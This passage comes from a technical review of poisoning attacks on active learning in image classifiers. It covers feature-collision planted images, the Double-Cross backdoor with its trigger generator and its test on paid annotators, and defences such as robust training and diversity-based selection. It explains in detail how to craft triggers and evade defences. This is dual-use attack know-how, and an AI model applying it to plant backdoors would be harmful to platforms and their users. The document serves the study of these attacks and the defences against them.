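| AudioSet | 1 | 100% | 1.6% | 0 | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| STL10 | 2 | 86.0% | 12.6% | 70 | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.2% | 1.3% | 84 | 42.8% | 34.1% |
| AudioSet | 2 | 99.8% | 1.6% | 1 | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Selection rates were very high in all six experiments. Enrichment was about 77 on CIFAR-10 with a one-layer head, compared with about 8 on STL10, because the planted items made up a much smaller share of CIFAR-10's larger pool.

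The loss of accuracy varies much more. Accuracy falls by far the most on STL10 with a one-layer head, from 86% to 34% according to the abstract. The other losses are between 9 and 17 percentage points, though the audio learner had low accuracy to begin with and ended not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

Müller and Böttinger say in their introduction that the selection rate is 94.8% even when clean items outnumber planted ones 50 to 1, but no row of the table matches this. The claim probably summarizes all the experiments, because the mean of the six selection rates is 94.8%. The chance figures also imply that clean items outnumbered planted ones by about 8 to 1 on STL10, 80 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and 62 to 1 on AudioSet, and these ratios average 50 to 1.

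### Contradictory labels or missing ones

Müller and Böttinger attribute the lost accuracy to the contradictory labels. But the learner made as many queries as there were planted items. If it queried all 500 planted items, it finished with only the 20 honest labels it had started with, about two per class, while the learner it was compared with had 520.

The results with two-layer heads suggest that having few honest labels matters more than having many contradictory ones. On STL10, the two-layer learner queried 430 planted images and 70 honest ones, which brought its honest labels to 90. It reached 70% accuracy even though contradictory labels made up more than four-fifths of its training data. On the audio data, the two-layer learner obtained only one honest label and did no better than the one-layer learner.

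The mathematics of a one-layer head points the same way. When the head trains on a labelled item, the gradient for the weights wₖ is

(pₖ − yₖ) z,

where yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If z is zero, the weights do not change at all. Only the biases move, and balanced labels push them towards equality, which does little harm when the classes are about equally common.

Planted items could still do some damage directly. Their features are not exactly zero, and in the one-layer experiments the planted items made up 96% of the training data, so training may have stopped before the head had learned much from the other 4%. Measuring accuracy after the first 20 labels would show how much each effect contributed, but Müller and Böttinger do not report that measurement.

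If the damage comes mostly from missing labels, it depends on the number of planted items relative to the labelling budget, and hardly at all on the size of the pool. Fifty planted items can waste at most 50 queries out of 500. If there were 500 planted items, a learner with a budget of 1,000 would still spend half its queries on items the attacker didn't plant. Like the digit attack of 2017, this attack delays learning. In the 2017 attack, though, correct labels on planted boundary points eventually helped the learner locate the true boundary, whereas here the head learns almost nothing from labels at zero features, however many it gets. An attacker who can keep adding items can prolong the delay indefinitely, using a minute or two of computing for each human label wasted.

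### Finding 500 images in the same place

The planted images are hard to spot by eye, but an operator should find them easily by looking at their features, which the operator already computes for every item in the pool. A plot by Müller and Böttinger shows all the planted items at a single point and the other items spread widely.

The simplest check is to measure the length of each feature vector. According to *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), images unlike the training data often have shorter feature vectors, so a short vector alone does not prove tampering. Hundreds of different photographs with almost the same short vector would be much stronger evidence.

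A standard outlier detector might miss the planted images. One common type measures how far an item's features are from the average features of each class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. Maximilian Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that for many image networks this detector tends to accept items with short feature vectors, including plain black images. They correct this by scaling all vectors to the same length before measuring the distance.

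An attacker could evade the length check by choosing a different m, such as the average features of the data, although zero worked better. Evading a search for near-duplicates is harder, because the attack relies on images from different classes sharing the same features. The attacker could make each cluster less conspicuous by using 50 collision points, each with ten images, one from every class. Nobody seems to have tested this against a learner with a frozen extractor.

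Another filter compares each labelled item with its nearest neighbours in feature space and removes it if its label is not the most common one among them. In *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), this filter caught 799 of 800 images made with the earlier kind of feature collision and removed only 0.6% of the clean images. Against 500 class-balanced images at one point in feature space, it should remove about nine in ten, and the rest would share a single label. But the filter needs labels, so it would act only after the annotator had wasted effort on the planted images. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) also warns that attackers can account for this filter when designing items.

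The learner can also avoid the cluster by selecting for diversity. Khosla and colleagues ran an experiment resembling the attack, but without an attacker or a frozen network, in *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions* (2022). They filled 80% of a CIFAR-10 pool with solid black images that had random labels. In a second version, the useless images had 100 different colours, and each colour had random labels from a set of three classes.

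| Acquisition function | Share of queries spent on black images | Share spent on images in 100 colours |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 80% | 79% |
| Least confidence | 90% | 53% |
| Margin | 78% | 95% |
| BALD | 19% | 81% |
| BADGE | 0.1% | 10% |
| Coreset | 0% | 0% |

BALD selects the items whose labels would be most informative about the model's parameters, and BADGE combines uncertainty with diversity. Coreset selects the item farthest in feature space from all those already chosen. After it selects one black image, every other black image is at distance zero from a chosen item and so ranks last.

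By the same reasoning, Coreset might query one planted image in Müller and Böttinger's attack, but should then not query the other 499. The colour experiment suggests that several collision points would work better than one against some rules, including BALD, but not against Coreset. To exploit Coreset, an attacker would need to plant items far from each other and from everything else. Zhi and colleagues left attacks on diversity-based rules to future work.

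### Unfreezing the extractor

Müller and Böttinger found one defence that worked, which is to train the extractor together with the head. They report that this "completely negates" the attack's effects, though they give no figures. The planted images still contain a recognisable bird or horse, and an extractor that is still being trained will learn to tell the birds from the horses. Training on correctly labelled distorted images is also a standard way to make a network resist such distortions, so the planted images strengthen the model.

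Müller and Böttinger nevertheless call the defence unsatisfactory, mainly because it comes too late. Training an extractor takes many labels, and the attacker can fill the labelled set with planted items before the operator has enough. It also takes far more computation than training a head, and brings back the risk of overfitting that freezing was meant to avoid. They left a better defence to future work.

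An operator might defend against this attack, without any training, by using an extractor the attacker does not expect. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, reports that feature collisions are impractical unless the attacker knows the extractor exactly, because images that collide in one network need not collide in another. Similarly, Zhi and colleagues found that when images were tuned to be uncertain for one model, a model with a different architecture, or just a different random start, queried them about as often as random choice would. But operators tend to pick from a few popular extractors, so an attacker unsure which of three is in use could prepare a third of the planted items for each, or try to make the same images collide in all three.

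Frozen extractors are still common in active learning. *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (2024) found that uncertainty sampling on features from large pre-trained networks could compete with diversity-based selection as early as the second round. The learner in *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) is a linear classifier on frozen features from DINOv2, a public image network. An attacker could prepare colliding images for this learner in the same way, although it may not be equally vulnerable because its acquisition function is more elaborate than entropy.

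No one appears to have published a replication of Müller and Böttinger's attack using newer extractors. The closest recent work is on attacks against finished models. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, altered images to disrupt their features in public networks and measured the effect on several tasks that use those features. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) likewise assumes an attacker who has the public extractor but no access to the model built on it, and aims for distortions that still work after the operator fine-tunes the extractor. If planted images could also be made to work after fine-tuning, unfreezing the extractor would be a weaker defence than it was in 2021.

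The defence in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) might overcome the objection about timing. It tunes a public extractor once to resist distorted images, aiming to let the operator reuse it for many tasks without retraining. An operator could install the tuned extractor before the first query, when the planted images would otherwise do the most harm. However, the defence was designed for attacks on finished models, and an attacker who obtained the tuned extractor could prepare new collisions against it.

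## Double-Cross: hidden triggers built to be queried

The Double-Cross attack, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021, plants a backdoor in a classifier, whereas boundary points and colliding images make the classifier perform worse overall. The attack works even when annotators label honestly.

The Double-Cross paper gives the example of an advertising platform whose classifier screens image ads for racist and other banned content. The platform keeps retraining the classifier on new ads and uses active learning to choose which ads people label. An attacker uploads harmless ads, each with the same faint pattern added. The pattern makes the classifier unsure, so the learner sends the ads to annotators, who see harmless ads and label them "acceptable". After retraining, the classifier associates the pattern with that label. The attacker then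 adds the pattern to a racist ad, and the classifier accepts it. The attacker can reuse the pattern on any number of other ads.

The planted ads really are acceptable, so annotators who label them that way make no mistake, although Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues write of misleading them. When the researchers tested this, paid annotators nearly always gave the acceptable label. A more careful annotator would give the same answer, and an operator who rechecks a sample of the labels will find nothing to correct. The harm comes from the pattern that every planted ad shares.

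### Learning a pattern under two penalties

Almost any fixed pattern could serve as a trigger if the learner were sure to train on it. Many backdoor attacks use a small square in the corner of the image, but that would probably not make the classifier unsure enough for the learner to query the image. Heavy noise might, but annotators would notice it.

The authors therefore trained a second neural network, the generator, to produce faint patterns that confuse the victim, the classifier under attack. The generator turns random numbers into a pattern, which the attacker adds pixel by pixel to a photograph of the target class, the class the attacker wants the victim to predict later. The generator does not take the photograph as input, so its patterns do not depend on any particular image. Its training uses two penalties.

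One penalty applies to the pattern's magnitude, measured by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Double-Cross penalised any pattern whose norm was below 10 or above 30. The upper limit keeps the pattern hard to see, and the lower limit stops the generator from meeting the upper one by shrinking the pattern to nothing. An attacker can choose both limits by looking at some images, without involving the victim.

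The other penalty is for selectability, which is how likely the learner is to query the image. To measure it, the attacker has to probe the victim by sending it the image with the pattern added and seeing the answer. In the grey-box case, the attacker can calculate the margin between the probabilities of the top two classes, p₁ and p₂. The penalty is 100 × (p₁ − p₂), so it falls as the two probabilities get closer.

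In the black-box case, the attacker sees only the victim model's predicted label. The penalty is 10 if that label is still the target class and zero otherwise, on the assumption that a misclassified image probably has a low-confidence prediction. This makes the penalty only a rough guide to which images the learner will query. If the victim labels a Rottweiler as a Doberman with 95% confidence, the penalty is zero, but the margin is too wide for the learner to query the image. If it gives "Rottweiler" 40% and "Doberman" 35%, the penalty is 10, even though the learner would readily query the image. The penalty works well enough in practice, presumably because faint noise usually pushes an image only just across the decision boundary.

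The generator's total loss over a batch of images is

L = Σ (magnitude penalties) + (1/k) Σ (selectability penalties),

where k is the number of patterns that stayed within the limits on the norm. A pattern outside the limits receives only the magnitude penalty, and the attacker does not spend a probe on it.

Double-Cross sums the magnitude penalties but averages the selectability penalties because the two kinds of failure have different consequences. If a planted image fails to confuse the victim model, the learner doesn't select it and the attacker can submit another. If a planted image has an obvious pattern, an annotator may raise the alarm and end the whole attack. In a batch where 48 patterns stay within the limits and have an average margin of 0.2, the selectability term is 20. If one of those margins were 0.9 instead, the loss would rise by only about 1.5. An additional pattern with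 a magnitude penalty of 6 would add the full 6, however large the batch. Training therefore pushes the generator to avoid even one conspicuous pattern but allows a few that the learner wouldn't select.

The attacker's third goal, which neither penalty covers, is to change how the victim behaves. To do this, the attacker picks one finished pattern and puts it on every planted image.

### How a correct label teaches the wrong association

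Images that an active learner queries also tend to be ones it learns from. When a network trains on a labelled image, the size of the gradient on the correct class's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. If the network recognises an image with 99% confidence, 1 − p is only 0.01, so it learns almost nothing from that image.

The learner in the ImageNet experiments queried only images with a margin below 0.3. Since p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, the margin is at least 2p₁ − 1, so p₁ was below 0.65 for every image queried. Each planted image the learner queried therefore gave the correct class a push of at least 0.35, or 35 times the push from the confidently recognised image.

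Before the attack, adding the pattern to a picture of a Rottweiler lowers the victim network's "Rottweiler" score. The annotator still labels the picture "Rottweiler", so training raises that score. The network can fit the label by getting better at recognising dogs under noise or by treating the pattern as evidence for the label. The pattern is probably easier to learn, because it is the same in every planted image while the dogs differ.

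In *Wicked Oddities*, Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen and colleagues point out that early clean-label attacks put the trigger on a random subset of the training data, although some images contribute much more to a backdoor than others. As a result, those attacks either needed many poisoned images or often failed. In Double-Cross, the learner does some of the selection for the attacker, because it discards the planted images that are easy for the victim model.

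### Strengthening the trigger after retraining

The pattern in a planted image has to be faint because a person will look at the image. After the model is retrained, the attacker's images only have to fool the classifier, so the attacker can brighten the pattern by multiplying its pixel values. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found this an effective way to raise the attack success rate.

Making the pattern stronger than it was during planting should get a rejected ad through the filter. Suppose the retrained filter scores a racist ad 5 points higher for "inappropriate" than for "acceptable", and the pattern at its planting strength adds 3 points to "acceptable". The filter still rejects the ad. If the filter responds in proportion to the pattern's strength, a pattern twice as strong adds 6 points and the ad gets through. Real networks respond only roughly in proportion, but the attacker can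 find a strength that works by trial and error.

On a platform that retrains on whatever users submit, a strong trigger should also help the backdoor last. If the filter is uncertain about the racist ad with the trigger, the learner will send it to an annotator, who will label it "inappropriate", and the next retraining will weaken the association. A trigger strong enough to produce a wide margin keeps the ad away from annotators.

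### A single round on ImageNet

The main experiments used ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The victim was a ResNet-50 network already trained on these photographs, and its first guess was right 76% of the time. The authors attacked it with 12 randomly chosen target classes. They simulated the stream version of active learning, with the margin threshold fixed at 0.3. Except in the experiments on repeated attacks, the victim retrained for only one round, so it saw each planted image once.

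Training one generator took at most about 520,000 probes of the victim, or 1,300 for each of 400 passes over the training images. One ImageNet class has about 1,300 photographs, so the attacker apparently needs a collection of that size, but only from the target class. For an ad filter, these would all be harmless ads.

After retraining, the victim assigned more than 90% of triggered images to the attacker's class and was as accurate as before on ordinary images. The attack worked in both the grey-box and black-box cases. In the paper's illustration with Rottweilers as the target class, a plain noise pattern about as faint as the generated trigger reached about 60%. The generator thus improved the attack considerably, but an attacker could still have done a good deal of damage without it.

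The noise alone is unlikely to have caused these errors. The attacker had trained the trigger pattern to make photographs of the target class harder to recognise, so a victim that had not yet trained on it should, if anything, have chosen that class less often.

Some of the attack's success depends on a scaling factor that a real attacker would have to guess. The authors multiplied each pattern by a fixed factor before planting it, and the best factor varied by class. In the grey-box case it was 2 for Rottweilers, 3 for crayfish and 6 for recreational vehicles. An attacker can freely adjust the trigger's strength after the victim retrains, but would have to wait for another retraining to test each new planting strength. With only one attempt, they might well do worse than the best results in the paper.

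### How small is a share below 0.1%?

With Rottweilers as the target class and no cap on planted images, the victim trained on about 1.2 million images, of which 778 (0.06%) were planted. The authors stress that the attack works when planted images amount to less than 0.1% of the real training data.

This share is less remarkable than it seems because ImageNet has a thousand classes, so an average class is only 0.1% of the data. The victim trained on 778 photographs with the trigger, equal to 61% of the 1,282 photographs in an average class, or about three for every five honest photographs of a Rottweiler. An ad filter with two classes might have hundreds of thousands of honest examples of "acceptable" ads. The ImageNet result cannot show whether an attacker would need a few hundred planted ads or a similar fraction of the class.

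Other attacks also succeed with very small shares of planted data. *DFB* (2023), a later clean-label attack that requires no training data from the victim, reports high success with 0.1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.025% of Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Carlini manipulated semi-supervised models with planted items equal to 0.1% of the dataset, which no annotator reviewed. Unlike these attacks, Double-Cross had to get its planted images selected by a learner that could ignore them.

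The paper's figures suggest a selection rate of about 60%, assuming the attacker submitted a triggered copy of each of the roughly 1,300 photographs used to train the generator. The learner queried 778. A higher margin threshold helps the attacker. In tests with Rottweilers as the target class, raising the threshold let more planted images into training. The authors considered 0.3 fairly strict.

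### Fewer images and repeated rounds

The authors also limited how many planted Rottweilers reached training. The attack succeeded much less often with 256 in a single round, but its success rate was reasonably high with 512. Two rounds of 256 worked better than one round of 512, although the victim trained on 512 planted images either way.

Repeated rounds also let the attacker use a fainter trigger. With toy terriers as the target class, the authors planted images with this trigger over as many as 14 rounds, and the success rate grew over that time. In both experiments the victim discarded the planted images after each round, so the attacker had to supply new ones to keep strengthening the association. Each experiment used a single class, so the size of the benefit may differ for others.

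When an attacker plants images over several rounds, the learner should accept fewer of them as the backdoor takes hold. Once the victim model has begun to associate the pattern with "Rottweiler", it classifies a new photograph of a Rottweiler with the same pattern by a wider margin, so the learner is less likely to query it. This is mostly a problem for the attacker if the backdoor later fades, for example because the operator retrains on a lot of new clean data. The attacker might then have to wait until the model is uncertain about the pattern again, or start over with a new one.

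### Weaker results on small images

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues repeated the black-box attack on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. They targeted each of the ten classes in each dataset in turn and ran 50 rounds of retraining, compared with one for most of the ImageNet experiments. Averaged over the classes, the attack succeeded 67.67% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 48.14% on SVHN. Both rates are far above the 10% expected from random guessing, but well below the ImageNet results.

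The table gives the averages and the classes that the authors report in detail. The last column compares the planted images in a round with all the training images of the target class.

| Dataset and target class | Attack success rate | Planted images per round | Relative to the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, airplane | 84.9% | 35 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, deer | 67.6% | 19 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, truck | 70.7% | 10 | 0.2% |
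| CIFAR-10, average | 67.7% | 28 | 0.6% |
| SVHN, digit 1 | 67.2% | 345 | 2.5% |
| SVHN, digit 2 | 53.3% | 272 | 2.6% |
| SVHN, digit 5 | 54.4% | 288 | 4.2% |
| SVHN, average | 48.1% | 283 | 3.9% |

The authors' explanation is that effective noise is harder to make for small images. This could plausibly explain the gap between ImageNet and the other two datasets, since a CIFAR-10 photograph has only 1,024 pixels in which to hide a pattern. It does not explain the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose images are the same size. The number of planted images does not explain that gap either, since the victim trained on about ten times as many in each SVHN round as in each CIFAR-10 round. The settings may be part of the reason, because the authors tuned the norm limits and the planting strength on one CIFAR-10 class, cats, and used the same values for every other class and for SVHN. They suggest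 that further tuning might have raised the success rates.

The victim networks' accuracy may also matter. The CIFAR-10 network was right 95% of the time, and a network that accurate rarely has low confidence, so a faint pattern would push few images below a fixed confidence threshold. That would explain why the learner trained on 28 planted images per round on CIFAR-10, compared with 778 on ImageNet.

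The CIFAR-10 experiment also ran for fifty rounds. If a platform retrained its classifier every week, the attacker would need to keep planting images for almost a year to match that, although some of the effect would presumably appear much sooner.

The victim network's size made no consistent difference to the attack's success rate. The authors attacked four CIFAR-10 networks of increasing depth, training a new generator for each, and the success rates from shallowest to deepest were 82%, 73%, 64% and 78%. These results give no sign that a bigger network's greater capacity to memorise a trigger made it easier to backdoor.

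### Training the victim to resist noise

The authors tried one defence, adversarially robust training, which trains a network to give the same answer for an image and for slightly altered copies of it. At each step, the training program searches for the most damaging alteration within a set distance, ε, and trains the network on the altered image. The resulting network should rely on the object in the picture and be little affected by faint noise, including a trigger.

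They started from a publicly available CIFAR-10 network trained with ε = 0.5 and continued the robust training in every round of the attack. A larger ε protects against stronger noise but lowers accuracy on ordinary images, from 95% with no protection to 92% at 0.25, 90% at 0.5 and 81% at 1.0. They did not test the defence on ImageNet because every published robust network they considered had lost at least 20% in accuracy.

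Robust training reduced the attack success rate to 15.5% after 50 rounds with a trigger at 0.75 times its original strength, and to 23.2% after 20 rounds at full strength. The authors expected that further rounds could add between one and ten percentage points to the full-strength figure. They had searched for settings that worked against the robust network, so these results describe an attacker who has adapted to the defence. The triggers were somewhat visible to people, but the objects remained easy to recognise.

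Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues conclude that robust training weakens the attack without preventing it, and that even these success rates would allow significant damage. How much damage depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who only needs one racist ad to appear can submit ten different ones. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 81% at a success rate of 15.5%, and 93% at 23.2%. But the platform would reject eight or nine of the ten, which gives it reason to close the account. Any ad the filter was unsure about would also go to an annotator, whose label would count against the backdoor. An attacker who needs one particular image to pass, such as a photograph of a specific person's face, can't improve the odds by submitting different images.

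Robust training therefore looks like a useful but computationally demanding partial defence against faint triggers. There is no reason to expect it to stop visible triggers, which can change an input by far more than the distance ε. With some kinds of trigger, robust training makes a network easier to backdoor.

### What the attack assumes

Half a million probes is a modest number for a service that classifies images automatically. At ten probes per second, they would take about 14 hours. On an ad platform where every probe is an uploaded ad, the attacker would have to upload hundreds of thousands of near-copies of the same harmless ads, which someone would probably notice. The paper reports that an attacker can manage with fewer probes. When the generator's training was stopped early, the victim could still learn the trigger, but the trigger was easier to see. Getting a faint pattern from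 few probes depended heavily on the generator's initial state.

In the experiments, the attacker also finishes probing an unchanging victim before submitting images for labelling. On many platforms, the probes themselves could be selected for labelling, because the learner considers every input it receives. As the generator improved, more of its probes would fall below the margin threshold, and the learner would query them. Annotators would correctly label these images as the target class, and the victim would retrain on them while the attacker was still fitting patterns to the old version. Because the probes would carry many different patterns, they would be unlikely to create a backdoor. They might even make the victim better at recognising the target class under noise, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants.

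Even with separate channels, the pattern is fitted to one victim at one moment. The images of Zhi and colleagues lost their advantage on separately trained networks, but a network retrained on some new data should stay closer to its earlier version than a separately trained one would. A Double-Cross attacker can also check the pattern with a few probes before planting anything. An outdated pattern can make the learner less likely to select the images, but if the learner does query them, the victim can still learn the association. The attacker can therefore partly compensate by submitting more images.

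The fixed threshold also favours the attacker. In the pool version, the planted images would have to be among the most uncertain items in the pool. A grey-box attacker might manage this, since the generator keeps lowering the margin past the threshold. In the black-box case, the penalty disappears as soon as the victim misclassifies the image, so nothing pushes the generator to bring the top two classes any closer together. However, a black-box attacker does not need to know how the learner scores uncertainty. The authors say that a grey-box attacker who optimised for the wrong acquisition function might do worse, but they leave this question open.

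ImageNet may be an easier target than the ad filter in the paper's example. More than a hundred of its classes are dog breeds, so a little noise can lead a network to give nearly equal probabilities to Rottweiler and some similar breed. With two classes, a margin below 0.3 requires a probability of "acceptable" between 0.35 and 0.65. The pattern would have to make the filter score a harmless ad as borderline racist while remaining almost invisible to people. An attacker could make this easier by starting from acceptable ads that are already close to the line, such as one for a documentary about racism. Honest annotators would also be most likely to disagree on these ads, so some might not get the label the attacker needs.

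### Trojans, evasion and ordinary poisoning

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues compare Double-Cross with three older types of attack. In a trojan attack, someone trains a network with a backdoor and releases it for others to use. In an evasion attack, the attacker adds noise to an input so that the finished model gets it wrong, without interfering with training. In general poisoning, the attacker adds harmful training data to make the model worse on all inputs.

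| Attack | Control over training | Pattern | Inputs the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | Full | One for all inputs, possibly visible | Those with the pattern |
| Evasion | None | Faint noise made for each input | Those with the noise |
| General poisoning | Part of the data | None | Potentially any |
| Double-Cross | Part of the data, if the learner queries it | One for all inputs, faint | Those with the pattern |

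Trojan attacks show how much controlling training helps an attacker. In *LIRA* (2021), the attacker trains the trigger and the poisoned network together, so that each adapts to the other. The triggers are faint, as in Double-Cross, but the reported success rate is 100% on several datasets, including CIFAR-10, where Double-Cross averaged 68%. A trojan attacker also assigns the labels, so the trigger doesn't need to make the network unsure.

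Double-Cross needs fewer probes than evasion when an attacker has many ads to get past the filter, because its trigger works on new ads without further preparation. An evasion attacker makes noise for each racist ad separately, though this requires no planting and no waiting for the platform to retrain. If each ad took 10,000 probes, the 520,000 used for Double-Cross would be enough for 52 ads. Double-Cross also suits a model that keeps changing, since retraining is what puts the backdoor into the model, whereas noise made for one version may fail on the next. And an evasion attacker has to probe the filter with racist ads, which could get the account closed, while a Double-Cross attacker shows the platform only harmless ads until the backdoor is in place.

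Double-Cross most closely resembles ordinary clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker contributes harmless-looking images before training starts and the victim trains on all of them. The main difference is that the victim trains on Double-Cross's planted images only if the learner queries them. If the learner queries 20% of them, the attacker has to submit five times as many to get the same number into training. The victim also sees each image fewer times. In ordinary poisoning, with 100 planted images and 50 passes over the dataset, the victim sees the trigger 5,000 times. In most of the ImageNet experiments with Double-Cross, the victim saw each queried image once.

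An ordinary attacker usually prepares the images on a stand-in network, because the victim model does not exist yet and cannot be probed. A Double-Cross attacker can test patterns on the real model, which is a considerable advantage but also ties the attack to that model. The Double-Cross pattern both makes the learner query the image and serves as the trigger. Zhi and colleagues later separated these two tasks by using a ready-made trigger and tuning the rest of the image to make the learner query it.

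Results from ordinary clean-label attacks therefore do not carry over directly to active learning. Mendez (2025), in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that backdoors are less effective when the attacker adds the trigger before the learner chooses its queries than when the attacker adds it to items already chosen. An experiment that puts triggers straight into the labelled set skips the stage at which the learner might have passed over those items, so it tends to overstate what an outsider can do.

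## Double-Cross images in front of paid annotators

In the ImageNet simulations, every triggered photograph the learner queried received its correct label automatically. In June 2020 Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested whether paid workers would supply the same labels. They used SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, which could send images to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

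The victim model was the authors' own ResNet-50, so the attack could not affect other SageMaker customers. Their institution's ethics board approved the study. The images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the authors saw no known risk to the workers.

### Which images went to people

The experiment used SageMaker's template for active learning, with its default settings where possible. By default, an image with a margin below 0.5 went to Mechanical Turk, and the model labelled the rest itself. An image could therefore go to a worker even if the model gave its leading class a probability of almost 0.75. Under the 0.3 threshold in the simulations, that probability had to be below 0.65.

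All the triggered images qualified. This was almost certain, because they were reused images that had been built for the stricter threshold and the same network. The result shows that a commercial service used a rule the attack could satisfy, but it is not a new test of how hard that rule is to satisfy.

An item that qualifies may still not be labelled by a person. *Bring your own model for Amazon SageMaker labeling workflows with active learning*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a template of this kind. Its workflow sends people only a subset of the low-confidence items, chosen by default through what AWS calls "random selection". In the worked example, people labelled 52% of the dataset and the model labelled 48%. When people label that much of a pool, enrichment cannot exceed about 1.9, however well an attacker designs the planted items.

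### A thousand images and five classes

The study used two sets of 500 images, one with triggers from the grey-box attack and one with triggers from the black-box attack. Both sets used the same photographs, 100 each of recreational vehicles, Rottweilers, crayfish, hummingbirds and great grey owls. The first three were target classes, and 35 photographs in each carried a trigger, so each set had 105 triggered and 395 clean images. The sets included clean images because a set of only triggered ones would have been unrealistic. Even so, triggered images made up 21% of what the workers saw, compared with 0.06% of the training data in the ImageNet simulation.

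Workers saw one image at a time and chose one of the five classes or "unsure", which SageMaker recommended offering for cases where a worker was not confident. Three workers labelled each image, and all 3,000 answers came back in less than an hour. SageMaker's guidelines for writing instructions did not mention manipulated images, and the instructions given to the workers did not warn about them.

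The workers gave 98.1% of triggered images the label the attacker wanted, and 99.1% of clean images the correct label. The authors report the three target classes as percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Trigger type and class | Clean images with correct label | Triggered images with desired label | Triggered images marked "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-box, recreational vehicle | 65 of 65 | 35 of 35 | 0 |
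| Grey-box, Rottweiler | 64 of 65 | 35 of 35 | 0 |
| Grey-box, crayfish | 65 of 65 | 34 of 35 | 1 |
| Black-box, recreational vehicle | 64 of 65 | 35 of 35 | 0 |
| Black-box, Rottweiler | 64 of 65 | 35 of 35 | 0 |
| Black-box, crayfish | 65 of 65 | 32 of 35 | 3 |

Of the 210 triggered images, 206 received the desired label. The other four, all crayfish, were labeled "unsure". No triggered image received a wrong class, but two clean images did. The 99.1% for clean images corresponds to 783 of 790, so four more misses were probably among the hummingbirds and owls.

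The pattern probably did make some crayfish harder to recognise. Workers labelled all 130 clean crayfish images correctly, and if the four misses had fallen at random among the 200 crayfish images, all four would have landed on triggered ones only about 1% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because crayfish were singled out only after the results were known. Double-Cross also multiplied the patterns on recreational vehicles by larger factors (6 and 8, compared with 3 for crayfish), and workers had no trouble with those images.

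Losses on this scale would do little to weaken the attack. In the simulation that trained on 778 planted Rottweilers, a 1.9% loss would remove about 15 of them. The highest rate in the table, 8.6%, would remove about 67 and leave about 711, and the attack still worked reasonably well with 512.

### What the workers were not asked

Nobody asked the workers whether an image looked altered. A worker who noticed an odd grain over a photograph of a Rottweiler would still have answered "Rottweiler", because that was the correct label. "Unsure" answers are therefore a poor measure of suspicion. One triggered image shown in the paper looks normal at ordinary size, but zooming in reveals a pattern. Workers also saw the images one at a time, which made it harder to notice that many shared a pattern. This might have been obvious if 35 of them had appeared side by side.

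The published figures appear to count images, not individual answers, since every percentage in the table matches a whole number of images. Ground Truth, the labelling service within SageMaker, merges several workers' answers into one label, according to AWS's *Enhanced data labeling*. If it took a simple majority, one of the three workers could have answered "unsure" for every triggered image without changing any label. The results therefore don't show how many workers were unsure.

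Even rare reports from workers could expose the attack. Suppose workers report one in every thousand triggered images they view. With 778 planted images, each shown to three workers, the chance of at least one report is about 90%. The test had no question that would have measured the reporting rate, so the 98.1% success rate on labels is weak evidence of the attacker's risk of discovery.

The five classes were also easy to tell apart. Rottweilers were the only dogs, so workers did not have to distinguish them from Dobermans, as they might have had to with all of ImageNet's classes. Labelling ads for the filter in the paper's example would be harder still, since honest annotators can disagree about borderline ads. The experiment is good evidence that people can recognise familiar objects through faint noise, but weaker evidence about labels that depend on judgement.

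The authors also did not retrain the model within SageMaker on the labels they collected. They argued that the attack would have the same effect as in their simulations, since the images were the same and nearly all had received the same labels. That is a reasonable inference for a network retrained in the same way. But the selection rule should have skipped many of the clean images, because an ImageNet network would be confident about them, and workers labelled them all. The authors therefore probably ran the labelling task separately from the selection rule. They appear to have checked the steps of the attack one at a time, without running the whole loop inside the service.

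### The service in 2026

Nobody can now repeat the experiment exactly, because Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026. Customers can no longer choose its workers for Ground Truth jobs, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Ground Truth stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026 (AWS, *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*). Existing customers can still use it with their own staff or an outside labelling company, and AWS still documents the workflow for customers who bring their own model.

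Mechanical Turk's workforce had probably changed before the closure. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* cites a 2023 study in which 46% of workers had used AI systems to do their tasks. A worker who gave such a system a triggered image of a Rottweiler would probably still get "Rottweiler" back, since noise fitted to one network often has little effect on another. But that answer would not show what a person notices, so a crowd test in 2025 would have been harder to interpret than the one in 2020.

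Ground Truth's built-in active learning does not use the fixed margin of the 2020 template. AWS's *Automate data labeling* describes a loop that begins with a random sample of the dataset:

1. People label the sample, and the service divides it into training and validation data.
2. The service trains a model and runs it on the validation data to find a confidence threshold. For image and text classification, the model's labels above that threshold should match people's at least 95% of the time.
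3. The model labels every remaining item whose confidence meets the threshold.
4. The service sends items with low confidence to people, retrains the model on the new labels and repeats the process.

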